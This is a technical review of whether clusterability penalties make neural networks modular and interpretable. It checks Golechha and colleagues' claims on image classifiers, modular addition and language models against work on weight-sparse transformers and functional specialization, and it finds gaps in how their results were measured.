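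Training from random weights is unlikely to produce exact copies, but it could easily produce four clusters that learn overlapping versions of the same task. Copies and specialists can satisfy the clusterability term equally well, so the task has to favour a division of labour. In experiments with small artificial networks, Béna and Goodman (2025, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*) found that dividing a network into modules does not generally guarantee specialization. Modules specialized only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources. If 16 neurons are enough for the whole task, there is little pressure to divide it.

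The 2021 version of the paper also reports that, in a deliberately simple case, specialization rose steadily with structural separation on three measures. Separation can therefore help when the task divides naturally. However, only extreme separation ensured specialization, and networks with moderately high separation sometimes had almost no specialization.

Silencing a cluster can show whether it is a specialist or a copy. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests proposed modules this way, measuring how selectively the silencing impairs a function and how much it damages others. The paper notes that individual units in most transformer-based models respond to combinations of features, with no clear specialization. A cluster of such neurons could be completely separate from other clusters and still take part in many unrelated functions.

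## What the constraint should cost in accuracy

Weakening the connections between clusters limits what a network can compute, so a clusterability loss may reduce its accuracy. The size of the drop depends on whether the task requires combining information from different clusters, and on whether other layers can combine it instead.

### What a block-diagonal layer loses

When C reaches 1, the layer is block-diagonal. With n neurons on each side and k equal clusters, it keeps n²/k of its n² weights. Golechha and colleagues write in the third version of their paper that 1,024 connections run between the modules of the CIFAR-10 network, and that setting them all to zero would remove only 0.37% of its parameters. But 1,024 is the number of weights inside the clusters. The loss penalizes the other 3,072, which are 1.1% of the parameters. Losing so small a share of its weights should hardly reduce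 this network's accuracy.

The kinds of function the layer can no longer compute matter more. Suppose a layer has four inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 at random, with x₁ and x₂ in one cluster and x₃ and x₄ in the other. If the task is to output the two sums x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄, separating the clusters doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best weights between them are zero and ordinary training would find those weights.

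Now suppose the task is to output the product x₁x₃. An ordinary layer needs only two ReLU neurons for this, because

x₁x₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₃) − 1.

Suppose one cluster reads x₁ and x₂ and the other reads x₃ and x₄. If the layer is block-diagonal and a linear output follows it, the network can only compute a function of x₁ and x₂ plus a function of x₃ and x₄, so it cannot compute the product x₁x₃. With x₂ and x₄ fixed, the outputs of any such sum for (x₁, x₃) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same total as its outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whereas the product's totals are 2 and −2. The network can therefore get the product's sign right in at most three of the four cases, however many neurons each cluster has, and its squared error can be no lower than if it always answered 0.

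The two-digit images that Filan and colleagues used cover both situations. Recognizing each digit splits into two separate jobs, but finding the last digit of their sum does not. Suppose one network receives only the left digit, another receives only the right digit, and we add their scores for each answer. Over all 100 pairs of digits, the correct answers get the same total score as the answers that are one too high (counting 0 as one above 9), because both totals include each network's score for every combination of digit and answer exactly once. The correct answer therefore can't score highest for every pair.

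Another layer can remove the problem. If a second hidden layer reads both clusters, it can compute the product there, and an earlier layer could compute it before the clusters begin. The large layer before the clustered one in the CIFAR-10 network could do this, so separating the clustered layer should cost little, and a good accuracy would reveal little about separating a whole network. (The stated parameter total is also 4,112 higher than the listed layers contain. This would fit an additional 64×64 layer and 16 biases, and such a layer could combine the clusters too if it comes after them.)

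### Counting linear regions

Golechha and colleagues give two theoretical arguments that clustering makes a network simpler. One concerns the number of regions of input space in which a ReLU network is linear. Each ReLU neuron is active on one side of a boundary in input space and inactive on the other. The boundary is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The network's output is a linear function of its input as long as the input doesn't cross any neuron's boundary, so the boundaries divide the input space into linear regions.

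A layer with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Golechha and colleagues argue that if the layer is split into separate clusters of n₁, …, nₖ neurons, this number falls to 2^n₁ + … + 2^nₖ. They multiply both expressions by the same factor for the previous layer. They conclude that clustering makes the network substantially simpler but less expressive.

The clusters' pattern counts should be multiplied, not added, because any pattern in one cluster can occur with any pattern in another. The product is again 2ⁿ for n neurons. For example, if three neurons each take a different input, their boundaries divide the input space into eight regions, whereas adding gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

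Clustering can still reduce the number of regions when a layer has more neurons than inputs, because the boundaries then can't produce every pattern. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n boundaries can create with d inputs. The other n − 1 boundaries cut a new boundary into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. It follows that R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), which works out to

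R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n neurons. The table compares this maximum for an ordinary layer with the maximum for equal clusters and with the sum.

| Layer | Ordinary maximum | Clustered maximum | Sum over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons, 4 inputs, 2 clusters | 163 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 32 |
| The same without biases | 128 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 32 |
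| 64 neurons, 16 inputs, 4 clusters | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ | 262,144 |
| 64 neurons, 64 inputs, 4 clusters | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 262,144 |

In the first row, clustering removes about a quarter of the possible regions, while the sum implies that it removes more than four fifths. The last row matches the clustered CIFAR-10 layer in size. If that layer's inputs can take any values, clustering doesn't reduce the maximum number of regions.

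The number of regions also predicts accuracy poorly. The two neurons that compute x₁x₃ share a single boundary and so create only two regions, but a block-diagonal layer with 121 regions can't compute that product.

A sum over clusters is useful for counting the linear functions someone must understand when studying each cluster separately. For the clusters in the first row, that is at most 11 + 11 = 22 functions, which together determine what the layer does in all 121 regions. For a single layer, this is no improvement over studying one neuron at a time, which takes two functions per neuron, or 16 in total. Studying clusters would save work if they remained separate over several layers.

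### Counting feature directions

The other theoretical argument starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, n neurons allow only n perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones.

Golechha and colleagues use the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that we can map m points into n dimensions while changing their squared distances by at most a fraction ε, as long as m is less than e^(ε²n/8). From this they infer that an ordinary layer of n neurons has about eⁿ nearly perpendicular directions, and that a layer split into clusters of n₁, …, nₖ neurons has about e^n₁ + … + e^nₖ.

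The sum includes only features that lie within a single cluster, but a block-diagonal matrix doesn't rule out features whose directions involve neurons in more than one. The simplest example is the identity matrix, which has C = 1. If its inputs come from ReLU neurons, they pass through the layer unchanged, so the layer can represent exactly the same features as the layer before it, including those that span several clusters.

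Leaving out the factor ε²/8 also makes the numbers look far larger than the lemma justifies. With ε = 0.5, the lemma guarantees about e² ≈ 7 directions for 64 neurons, and about 4e^0.5 ≈ 7 for four clusters of 16. Both are well below the 64 perpendicular directions available anyway. For a layer of 512 neurons, the lemma guarantees nearly 9 million directions, but for a cluster of 128 it guarantees only about 55, fewer than the cluster's 128 perpendicular ones. Restricting every feature to one cluster would therefore severely constrain a wide layer, but the clusterability loss doesn't impose that restriction.

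Separation limits which features a neuron can tell apart. Suppose a layer has four inputs in two clusters of two, and one feature has the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) while another has the direction (1, 1, −1, −1). These are perpendicular, so a neuron that reads all four inputs can respond to either feature and ignore the other. But a neuron in the first cluster receives only the first two inputs, which are the same for both features, so it has to respond to both or neither. This limits what this layer can compute, but a later layer that reads both clusters can still separate the two features.

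Golechha and colleagues write that clustering exponentially reduces the search space for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into interpretable features. Training one autoencoder per cluster would be easier, but it would miss features that span clusters or split them into fragments.

### Comparisons that would measure the cost

Theory therefore can't be used to predict how much the constraint will reduce accuracy. A researcher could train the same network with and without the clusterability loss and compare the accuracies, but a difference could come from having fewer useful weights, from how those weights are arranged, or from training with a large additional loss. Separating these explanations would require several more networks. The table lists them for the 64×64 layer with four clusters and shows whether Golechha and colleagues report each comparison.

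| Network | Weights in the layer | What the comparison measures | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,096 | Total cost of the clusterability loss | Partly |
| Block-diagonal from the start | 1,024 in four blocks | Whether the loss does better than leaving out the cross-cluster weights | No |
| Equally sparse, no clusters | 1,024 scattered, 16 per neuron | Cost of the arrangement, given the number of weights | No |
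| Narrower and dense | 1,024 (for example, 64 × 16) | Whether four separate clusters are better than one small layer | No |
| Clustered, with several λ and seeds | 4,096, with varying C | How the cost rises with separation | No |

A block-diagonal layer can compute everything that a clustered layer with C = 1 can, so any gap in accuracy between them must come from training. If there is no gap, the clusterability loss is unnecessary in networks trained from scratch, because a researcher could just leave out the cross-cluster weights. This would also avoid three quarters of the layer's multiplications. The loss has a clearer purpose in a pretrained network, where deleting these weights all at once would destroy much of what the network has learned.

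The comparison with scattered weights shows how much accuracy is lost to separation itself. On the product task, the scattered network should do better, because some of its neurons can read both x₁ and x₃. On the task with two sums, the scattered network might do worse, because it could lack a connection that the task needs.

The narrower network can have 1,024 weights in this layer if it keeps the 64 inputs and reduces the outputs to 16. Reducing both sides to 32 neurons gives the same number of weights, but it also halves the 262,144 weights of the previous layer.

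A curve of accuracy against C would show whether most of the separation is possible with little loss of accuracy and only the last part causes a large loss. If training found the exact minimum of the total loss, raising λ could never lower C or the task loss, so a curve that goes up and down would indicate noise from training. Repeating each setting with several random seeds would show how large that noise is. Because rescaling neurons can inflate C, the weights should be normalized before C is measured. Another quick check is to set the remaining cross-cluster weights to zero after training and measure accuracy again. A large drop would mean that the network still relied on them.

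Golechha and colleagues compare clustered and ordinary networks, but don't show their accuracies side by side in a table. They left the trade-off curve to future work in the second version of their paper and didn't include one in the third. For Pythia-70m, they report that C reached 0.98 with two clusters and 0.95 with eight after two epochs of fine-tuning, but they don't give the corresponding language-modelling losses.

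Their test on GPT-2 comes closest to a curve. For the input and output matrices of each MLP block, they trained with the clusterability loss until C stopped rising or performance began to get worse, and plotted the highest C they reached. This gives one point per matrix, roughly where performance starts to decline, though they don't define how large a decline counts. They also tested the matrices individually, so the declines could add up when all of them are clustered together. In the third version, they conclude that overall performance did not decrease, although they also report that the clustered Gemma model did worse than the ordinary one. Filan and colleagues report accuracies with and without their methods, but not the other comparisons.

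### A measured cost from weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured in much more detail how much a related constraint hurts performance. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. Like the equally sparse network in the table, their models have no clusters, and training determines which weights remain. But their models are far sparser. The sparsest keep about one weight in 1,000, whereas a layer with four clusters keeps one in four.

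Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then usually lowers the number kept gradually over the first half of training. It also limits activations, so that about one in four is nonzero.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a fixed loss while they held every neuron and channel outside it at its average activation. A circuit's size is its number of nonzero weights. They compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python code, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Matching the loss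 matters because a less capable model might have small circuits only because it has learned less. The circuit sizes that Golechha and colleagues report for clustered networks would be easier to interpret if the models were matched for loss in the same way.

When the total number of parameters is constant, making a model sparser raises its loss but shrinks its circuits. In the models that Gao and colleagues plot, the number of nonzero weights ranges from 0.9 to 14.8 million, the loss from roughly 0.9 to 1.3, and the average circuit from roughly 500 to 4,000 weights. When they kept the number of nonzero weights constant and made the model larger, the loss fell and the circuits shrank. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of weights. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

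Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They also say that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable is an open challenge.

Much of this overhead probably comes from multiplying by zeros. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, contiguous blocks of numbers. On the H100, a widely used graphics processor, the units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units that can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights remained.

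Block-diagonal layers should largely avoid this problem, since each block is an ordinary dense matrix and the processor can skip the weights between blocks. If the blocks are wide enough, a layer with k clusters would need about 1/k of the multiplications. Blocks of 16 neurons are too small to use the fast units well, and a layer with small cross-cluster weights saves no computation until those weights are deleted. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, also keep their weights in dense blocks, and Gao and colleagues suggest combining these models with weight sparsity.

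They also tried replacing the hard limit on nonzero weights with a smooth penalty, but the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity. Lowering the number of nonzero weights gradually helped substantially, although some schedules that made most of the reduction in the first few steps ended with a similar loss. A gradual reduction allows more training before most weights are removed, which makes it easier to tell which ones are worth keeping. Fixed clusters remove that choice, so a gradual reduction may help less with them.

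Circuits in sparse models can have few outside connections, although the models don't separate into independent parts. The four main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The circuit for counting nested brackets is less isolated, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

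## Do clusters specialize in image classifiers?

A clusterability loss helps interpretability only if the clusters perform different functions. Golechha, Cope and Schoots tested this on image classifiers in 2024 and reported that each cluster specializes in particular classes. Golechha and colleagues repeated the claim in the second version of their 2025 paper and withdrew it in the third.

The experiments use two small networks without biases. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, which makes 54,912 weights. The CIFAR-10 network has the same hidden layers, preceded by a 16-channel convolutional layer. Training with the 2024 recipe, which uses one ordinary epoch and ten epochs with the clusterability term, brought both networks' scores for four clusters to 0.99.

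### Switching clusters on and off

To find out what a cluster does, Golechha and colleagues set the activations of some clusters to zero and measure the accuracy on each class of images separately. They do this in two ways:

1. In the ON test, they silence every cluster except one. If accuracy on a class stays high, the remaining cluster is sufficient for that class.
2. In the OFF test, they silence one cluster and leave the rest active. If accuracy on a class collapses, the silenced cluster is necessary for that class.

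Four clusters and ten classes give 40 results for each test. The table lists the usual interpretation of each combination.

| Accuracy on a class, only this cluster ON | Accuracy on the class, only this cluster OFF | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The cluster is a specialist for the class |
| High | High | The cluster can recognize the class, but so can the others |
| Low | Low | Several clusters have to work together |
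| Low | High | The cluster adds little |

Four identical copies of a classifier would fall in the second row for every class, so the two tests together can distinguish copies from specialized clusters.

On CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues report that cluster 3 is both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, as cluster 1 is for trucks. Cluster 0 mainly recognizes ships but also helps with airplanes and birds. They suggest this is because all three have a pointed front end, such as a nose or a beak. A blue background seems at least as likely an explanation, since photographs of all three often show sea or sky. On MNIST, they also found clusters that could recognize certain digits almost without the other clusters.

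### What the tests can miss

A cluster can give high accuracy on a class without being able to recognize it. Suppose clusters 0, 1 and 2 together recognize every class correctly, except that their score for "deer" is always 5 points too low, so they never answer "deer". Cluster 3 adds 5 points to the "deer" score on every image. With only cluster 3 ON, the network always answers "deer" and gets 100% of the deer right. With only cluster 3 OFF, it gets none of them right. Cluster 3 therefore passes both tests as a deer specialist, even though it responds to every image in the same way.

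The example is more plausible because these networks have no biases, so if an output needs a constant offset, hidden neurons that are active on nearly every image have to supply it. Counting how often the network labels other images "deer" in the ON test would reveal such a cluster. The OFF test could hold the silenced neurons at their average activation instead of zero, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse transformers. Cluster 3 would then keep adding its 5 points, and accuracy on deer would not change.

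The tests also need a comparison with neurons that don't form a cluster. Silencing any 16 of the 64 neurons in a hidden layer will hurt some classes more than others, and among 40 combinations of cluster and class, a few will stand out by chance. Hod and colleagues made this comparison in ordinary networks, using random sets of neurons. For image classifiers, the second version of the 2025 paper shows ON and OFF results only for networks trained with the clusterability loss. It gives no error bars and doesn't mention repeated runs. Repeated runs would show whether some cluster always specializes in a class such as deer, though its number could change from run to run because the numbering is arbitrary.

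Golechha and colleagues also report that their clustered CIFAR-10 network is more than 95% accurate for every label, but they don't specify whether they measured this on training or test images. Filan and colleagues trained much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with randomly rotated, shifted and flipped copies of the images, and reached a test accuracy of 86 to 90% before pruning. A network with one convolutional layer is very unlikely to do better on new images after 11 epochs, so the 95% is probably training accuracy. If the ON and OFF tests also used training images, they partly measure which clusters helped the network memorize which images.

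Even a perfect test of this kind would detect only specialization by class. The CIFAR-10 classes are not independent subtasks, because recognizing a ship and recognizing a truck both require finding edges, surfaces and colours. One cluster could specialize in colour and another in outlines, and if every class needed both, the two tests would show only that the clusters work together. The penalty also doesn't encourage the network to handle each class in a single cluster. Each output neuron receives input from all 64 neurons of the last hidden layer, so it can combine evidence from all four clusters without increasing the penalty.

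### Effective circuit size

The other measurement asks how much of the network a single label needs. Effective circuit size is the fraction of a model's parameters that remains after pruning everything that one label can do without. Golechha, Cope and Schoots base the pruning on an existing procedure called Automated Circuit Discovery:

1. Choose a label and start from the whole trained network.
2. Remove weights that contribute little to that label, using the loss and the accuracy to decide which ones can go.
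3. Repeat until no more weights can go without harming performance.
4. Divide the number of remaining weights by the number of parameters in the whole network.

They did this for all ten labels, in a clustered and an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits were 33.3% to 90.0% larger, depending on the label, with an average of 61.25%. On MNIST they were 8.3% to 67.7% larger, and the ten printed figures average about 37.5%. Measured relative to the ordinary network, the clustered network's circuits were about 37% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 26% smaller on MNIST. All the circuits are small, containing at most about 1% of the parameters on CIFAR-10 (roughly 2,700 weights) and 3.5% on MNIST (roughly 1,900 weights).

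The direction is the same for all 20 labels, which is some evidence of a real difference between the two pairs of networks. But the ten labels of one network are not independent experiments, because all ten circuits come from the same trained weights. If one training run happened to produce compact circuits, it would do so for all ten labels.

The individual percentages are less precise than they look. All ten CIFAR-10 figures match, to the printed decimal, fractions with a denominator of 10 or less, such as 6/7 (85.7%) and 5/9 (55.6%). Exact counts of hundreds or thousands of weights would almost never produce ten such fractions. Either the percentages come from rounded circuit sizes, or the pruning removed weights in large batches. If the 85.7% comes from rounded sizes of 7 and 13 units, the true increase could be anywhere from 67% to 108%.

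The size of the pruned circuit also depends on which images are used to check performance, and the preprint doesn't specify them. If they all had the chosen label, a tiny circuit would be enough. In the MNIST network, one could keep only a single path of three positive weights, from a central pixel through both hidden layers to the output for that digit. Whenever the pixel is lit, that output would be positive and the other nine would be zero, so the network would classify nearly every image of the digit correctly without being able to distinguish it from other digits. The reported circuits are hundreds of times larger, so the check probably included other digits, or the pruning stopped long before it reached the smallest circuit.

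A more basic objection is that the clustered network has fewer weights to prune. Three quarters of the weights in its clustered layer connect different clusters, and the penalty has already driven them close to zero. Suppose that a fraction s of an ordinary circuit's weights lies in this layer and that clustering simply removes three quarters of them. The ordinary circuit is then larger by a factor of

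1/(1 − 0.75s).

This equals 1.61 when s is about 0.51, and 1.375 when s is about 0.36. The missing cross-cluster weights alone would therefore account for the whole difference if about half of an ordinary CIFAR-10 circuit lies between the hidden layers. For MNIST, a little over a third would be enough, provided that the clustered matrix is in the same place. Counting the weights in each layer of each circuit would show whether this is what happened.

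A circuit with fewer weights is still easier to read, whatever made it smaller. But if the circuits are smaller because the layer has fewer usable weights, an equally sparse layer without clusters would have circuits just as small. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, for example, have small circuits but no clusters.

The 2024 preprint also claims that the circuits for different labels are disjoint, but it doesn't report a measure of their overlap. In the CIFAR-10 network, the circuits could be disjoint only from the clustered layer onwards, because all labels share the earlier layers. A simple measure of overlap would be the number of weights that two labels' circuits share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses.

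### The withdrawn preprint

On 26 July 2025, Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint and explained that some of its interpretations were incorrect. In further experiments, the techniques "did not scale well". The withdrawal note refers readers to the 2025 paper for corrected results.

The correction came in stages. The second version of the 2025 paper, released that February and titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, still reports that the clusters specialize. It repeats the preprint's 61.25% figure, its ten CIFAR-10 percentages and its ten MNIST percentages. Between the two papers, Golechha and colleagues had changed the printed formula for the clusterability score, doubled the penalty strength given in the text and replaced spectral clustering with arbitrary blocks. New networks trained under the new recipe could not have matched 20 old measurements to the decimal.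 The circuit sizes in the second version therefore describe the 2024 networks and do not independently confirm the earlier result.

In the third version, posted the day before the withdrawal, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits". The comparison is important because the earlier finding, that some clusters matter a great deal for some classes, can also be true of an ordinary network, in which case it is not evidence that the loss causes specialization. The claim about circuits is still open to the objection that a layer with fewer usable weights has less to prune.

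### A test on ImageNet-100

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) later used the clusterability loss as a baseline for a competing method in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their network has three convolutional layers followed by three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and they divided one or two of the hidden layers into 4, 8 or 16 modules. They conclude that the clusterability loss lowers accuracy and doesn't make the modules specialize in meaningful categories.

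Their measure of specialization starts from a simple question: which module responds most strongly to an image? The strength of a response is the square root of the module's summed squared activations. They then compute the mutual information between the image's class and the strongest module,

MI = Σ p(c, m) log[p(c, m)/(p(c)p(m))],

where p(c, m) is the fraction of images that belong to class c and activate module m most strongly, and p(c) and p(m) are the overall fractions for that class and that module. If the choice of module has nothing to do with the class, MI is 0. If four modules each respond most strongly to a quarter of the images, and all images of a class go to the same module, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

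This is a useful additional check on a larger task, but the measure can understate specialization in clustered networks because it depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary in ReLU networks. If one cluster's activations are ten times larger than the others', that cluster will respond most strongly to almost every image, and the mutual information will be close to 0 even if the four clusters do entirely different things. Dividing each cluster's response by its average over all images would remove most of this effect.

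The method that Rossigneux and Haroun propose makes the modules compete for images instead of constraining the weights directly. During training, only the module with the strongest response in each layer stays active. One additional loss term rewards a clear winner for each image, and another rewards spreading the images evenly over the modules. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. A high score on the mutual information measure is partly built in, because the two extra terms directly reward a clear and varied choice of module. The link to meaningful categories isn't built in, because those terms don't use the class labels.

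They also ran a version in which all modules stayed active during training. The modules still came to respond to different classes, but they relied on each other and could not classify images alone. A module that responds most strongly to dogs may therefore still fail the ON test for dogs. The ON test is the more relevant of the two measurements for interpretability, because anyone who wants to study a module in isolation has to know that it works in isolation.

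### Tasks whose parts are known

Specialization is hard to recognize with image classes because nobody knows how the task ought to divide. Filan and colleagues built several artificial tasks that avoid this problem, but trained on them without a clusterability loss. One task uses pairs of images placed side by side. A network could process each half separately if the two pictures differ, but needs only one half if they match.

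Convolutional networks tend to ignore where in the image something is, so they receive the two pictures in separate colour channels instead. The table gives results before pruning. The gap is how far the trained networks' n-cut falls below that of their shuffled copies, and the counts are the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies.

| Network and pictures | Gap, matching pictures | Networks | Gap, different pictures | Networks |
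|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.063 | 2 of 5 | 0.438 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, clothing | 0.137 | 4 of 5 | 0.365 | 5 of 5 |
| Convolutional, digits | −0.023 | 0 of 5 | 0.035 | 1 of 5 |
| Convolutional, clothing | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 0.043 | 3 of 5 |

The effect is in the same direction in all four rows, and it is clear in the fully connected networks. Before pruning, it holds for both clothing and digits, but after pruning the two clothing gaps are nearly equal. In the convolutional networks the gaps are tiny, and after pruning none of the 20 networks beats all its shuffles.

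The two kinds of task also differ in difficulty, which weakens the comparison. The fully connected networks reached 99.3% test accuracy on matching digits but 92.6% on different ones. On clothing, they reached 94.0% and 71.6%. A harder task may change the weights more during training and so cluster them more, whether or not the task has separate parts.

Another of their tasks involves intermediate results that many outputs share. The network receives two numbers, x and y, and computes 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is the sum of a different subset of the nine terms 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y², and every subset is used. An efficient network would compute each term once and then add up the right ones for each output. All five networks trained on this task without regularization were more clusterable than all their shuffles, both before and after pruning. The gap after pruning was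 1.29, more than four times the 0.30 for ordinary digits.

Mixed data sets gave the opposite result. Networks trained on digits mixed with images of vertical lines had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either kind alone, whether the two kinds shared labels or had separate ones (0 to 4 for lines, 5 to 9 for digits). The n-cut was higher with separate labels (8.26) than with shared labels (7.955), although separate labels should have made a division easiest. Dropout didn't change the pattern. With it, the n-cut was 6.85 for lines, 8.35 for digits, and 6.93 and 7.78 for the two mixtures. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are artificial and that networks trained on them with dropout reached only 29.6% test accuracy.

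A task that divides into parts may thus encourage clusters to form, though not reliably. The case for a clusterability loss depends on the reverse, that forcing a network into clusters makes the clusters specialize in those parts. None of these experiments tested whether one cluster handles the left picture and another the right.

### How much separation specialization requires

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this reverse direction by fixing the degree of separation. Their network consists of two groups of 100 neurons. Within a group, every neuron connects to every other, and each group receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The network has to output one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each group produces an answer, and the network uses the more confident one. The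 groups therefore have to communicate, but each only needs to send the other whether its digit is odd or even.

The researchers varied the fraction p of possible connections between the groups from 1 in 10,000, which is a single connection in each direction, to all of them. They ran each setting ten times and measured specialization in three ways:

- They passed each group's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze the rest of the network, and retrained only the final connections to name one of the two digits. A specialist should succeed with its own digit and fail with the other.
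- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that could best name a given digit, and counted how many of them lay in each group.
- They compared a group's activations on pairs of inputs that share one digit. In a specialist, the activations should hardly change when only the other group's digit changes.

Each method gives a group one score for its own digit and one for the other group's digit. The final measure is the difference between the two scores divided by their sum. For example, a group that identifies its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 10% of the time gets 0.8.

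Newman's Q for this network is ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist. Q ranges from 0 to 0.5. On the bottleneck and correlation measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means p was below about 0.01. The measure based on selected weights began to rise at a lower Q, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4, or p about 0.11. At a Q of 0.35, which indicates strong separation, the groups could have little or no specialization.

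These thresholds can be converted to the within-cluster share C. If all connections are equally strong, C is 1/(1 + p), which equals Q + ½, so a Q of 0.49 corresponds to a C of 0.99 and a Q of 0.35 to a C of 0.85. Golechha, Cope and Schoots reached a C of 0.99, which is about where specialization only begins to appear on two of Béna and Goodman's three measures. The conversion is rough because the image classifiers have four clusters and weights of many different sizes.

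In other respects, the image classifiers are less favorable to specialization. Béna and Goodman gave each group its own digit, so a group could learn about the other digit only through the connections between them. In the CIFAR-10 network, the layer before the clusters sends information about the whole image to all four. Béna and Goodman's groups also had few connections between them, so most neurons could not send signals directly to the other group. A penalty on squared weights leaves thousands of weak connections, so every neuron can still send a weak signal that later weights may amplify.

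The obvious next experiment is to combine a clusterability loss with a task whose parts are known. Filan and colleagues tested their eigenvalue penalty only on ordinary digits, and Golechha and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 for their image experiments. In the closest result, Brain-Inspired Modular Training separated two unrelated formulas into two modules by penalizing connection length. For images, a researcher could train a network to name both digits in a side-by-side picture, penalize the connections between two clusters in every hidden layer, and then run the OFF test. Silencing one cluster should destroy accuracy on one digit and leave the other intact if the clusters specialize, but do little harm to either digit if the clusters are copies. Training the same network without the penalty would show whether the penalty caused any specialization.

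## Do clusters specialize in small transformers and language models?

Golechha and colleagues also applied the clusterability loss to four transformers: a one-layer model that adds numbers, and the pretrained language models Pythia-70m, GPT-2 small and Gemma-1B. The addition task is a good test for specialization because researchers know how ordinary networks solve it, and each cluster could compute a different part of that solution.

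### Modular addition

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. The input consists of a, b and an equals sign. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7, and there are 113² = 12,769 possible inputs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that a one-layer transformer learns for this task. It represents numbers as angles:

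1. For each of a few whole-number frequencies f, the embedding (the table that turns each input token into a list of numbers) represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πfa/113, and b in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of 2πf(a + b)/113, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output layer gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly the sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies.

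Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Because cosines repeat after a full turn, totals above 112 wrap around automatically. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.9985. If we add f = 14, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 8, score 1.901. The margin grows about 64-fold, from 0.0015 to 0.099.

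The score is a sum of contributions from each frequency, so each cluster could compute one or two of these contributions without information from the others. A clusterability loss could therefore make the clusters specialize here.

Golechha and colleagues trained a transformer with a residual stream of 128 entries, four attention heads and 128 MLP neurons. They followed Nanda and colleagues' procedure but used more training data, to shorten the long delay between memorizing the training examples and generalizing to new ones. (Their table of settings is probably out of date. It lists the same training fraction as Nanda and colleagues used, 30%, and only 200 passes through the data, though the original network needed thousands.) They report that every component became completely clusterable and that the model still solved the task completely.

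"Every component" probably doesn't include the embedding. If the embedding were block-diagonal too, each number's embedding would occupy only one quarter of the residual stream. With matching labels in all the other matrices, numbers from different quarters could then affect the same neuron only through the attention scores, which would make them very hard to add. Golechha and colleagues also found that the embeddings contain the same kind of sharp frequencies as those of Nanda and colleagues, which suggests that the embeddings were unconstrained, because an entry that was zero for three quarters of the numbers would be spread over many frequencies.

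They conclude from these frequencies that the clustered model learned the same algorithm as an ordinary one. That is likely, but the embeddings only show how the model represents the numbers, and later layers could combine those representations in more than one way. They also argue that n completely separate clusters make the search for circuits in the attention matrices n times simpler. This argument is based only on the number of weights, so it would apply equally to clusters that all do the same job.

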